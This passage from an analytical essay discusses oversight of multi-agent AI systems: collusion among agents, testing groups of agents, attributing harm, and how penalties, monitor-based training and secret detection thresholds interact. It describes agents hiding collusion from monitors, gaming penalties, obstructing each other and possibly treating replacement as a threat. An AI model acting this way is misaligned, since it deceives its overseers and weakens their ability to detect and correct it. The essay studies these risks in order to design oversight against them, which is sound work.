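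Different models may also work against each other. Del Giudice and colleagues saw agents split into factions when they could see which model family everyone belonged to, so hiding that information is a sensible precaution. Hiding it won't prevent conflicts over incompatible tasks, which occurred even between copies of Claude. A designer who gives agents opposed goals so that they check each other, as Drexler proposed, should expect some to obstruct each other's work too.

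### Judging the group

Overseers who watch agents one at a time can miss what they do together. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) argues that safety researchers should evaluate societies of agents as governed systems, as well as check whether each agent is aligned. Reid and colleagues suggest assembling the agents as they will work in practice, starting with a small group and few permitted actions, then introducing faults such as delayed replies and corrupted messages.

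This kind of testing requires many runs, because the number of situations grows rapidly with the number of agents and the same starting point can lead to different results. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs of each situation. Agents also adapt to each other, so test results from six months ago may no longer apply.

The tester also has to choose what to measure. The Cournot score can be perfect even when customers pay a monopoly price, which reporting prices alongside market shares would have revealed. A team's regret can also stay low while one member loses a lot.

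An overseer who finds harm may not be able to tell which agent caused it. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can emerge from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Penalising the whole group avoids having to identify who was responsible, but it gives every member a reason to help hide what happened. Exempting the first member to report would weaken that incentive.

Much of the technology for supervising groups of agents doesn't exist yet. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists the work the foundation wants to fund, including tools that detect collusion from incomplete records and trace failures to particular agents. These tools would have to work when the agents belong to several organisations, none of which can see everything.

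### When countermeasures get in each other's way

Severe penalties can make an overseer seem more threatening, which is a reason to oppose it in Walt's theory. They can also discourage honesty about small mistakes. Suppose an agent has broken a minor rule and has a 30% chance of getting caught if it hides this. If the penalty is 10 whether or not it owns up, its average penalty is 3 for hiding the mistake and 10 for admitting it. If the penalty for an admitted mistake is only 1, the agent does better by being honest. Similarly, the enforcement program in the Cournot experiment started with a warning and gave firms a way back to good standing.

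Proposals also conflict over whether to use the results of monitoring in training. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents negative rewards when a detector finds signs of collusion, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose training models on their enforcement program's decisions. But an agent can avoid such a penalty either by not colluding or by hiding the signs. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against training on agents' messages or safety monitors' scores. Anderson similarly warns that adding another AI grader won't solve the problem if the bad behaviour still earns a high reward.

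A possible compromise is to train on results that are hard to fake, such as the prices customers paid, and use the monitors that read agents' reasoning for detection only. This would take some discipline, because an overseer that retrains a model every time a monitor finds something, and stops when the monitor no longer does, is using the monitor as a training signal.

Overseers also have to decide how much to tell agents about the rules. The Cournot experiment's enforcement rules were public, and each firm could see both its own status and its rival's. Predictable rules may make an overseer seem less threatening, but agents can learn to stay just inside them. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend hiding from agents the exact trigger for automatic limits on shared resources. An overseer could combine the two approaches by publishing what is forbidden and the penalties, while keeping the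 detection thresholds secret.

Cartel theory implies that replacing agents frequently should make them more willing to report each other. But an agent that expects to be replaced soon has little reason to care about a suspension or a bad reputation, and one with lasting goals might see replacement as a threat. Moving agents between teams instead of retiring them would break up partnerships while leaving each agent with a record to protect.
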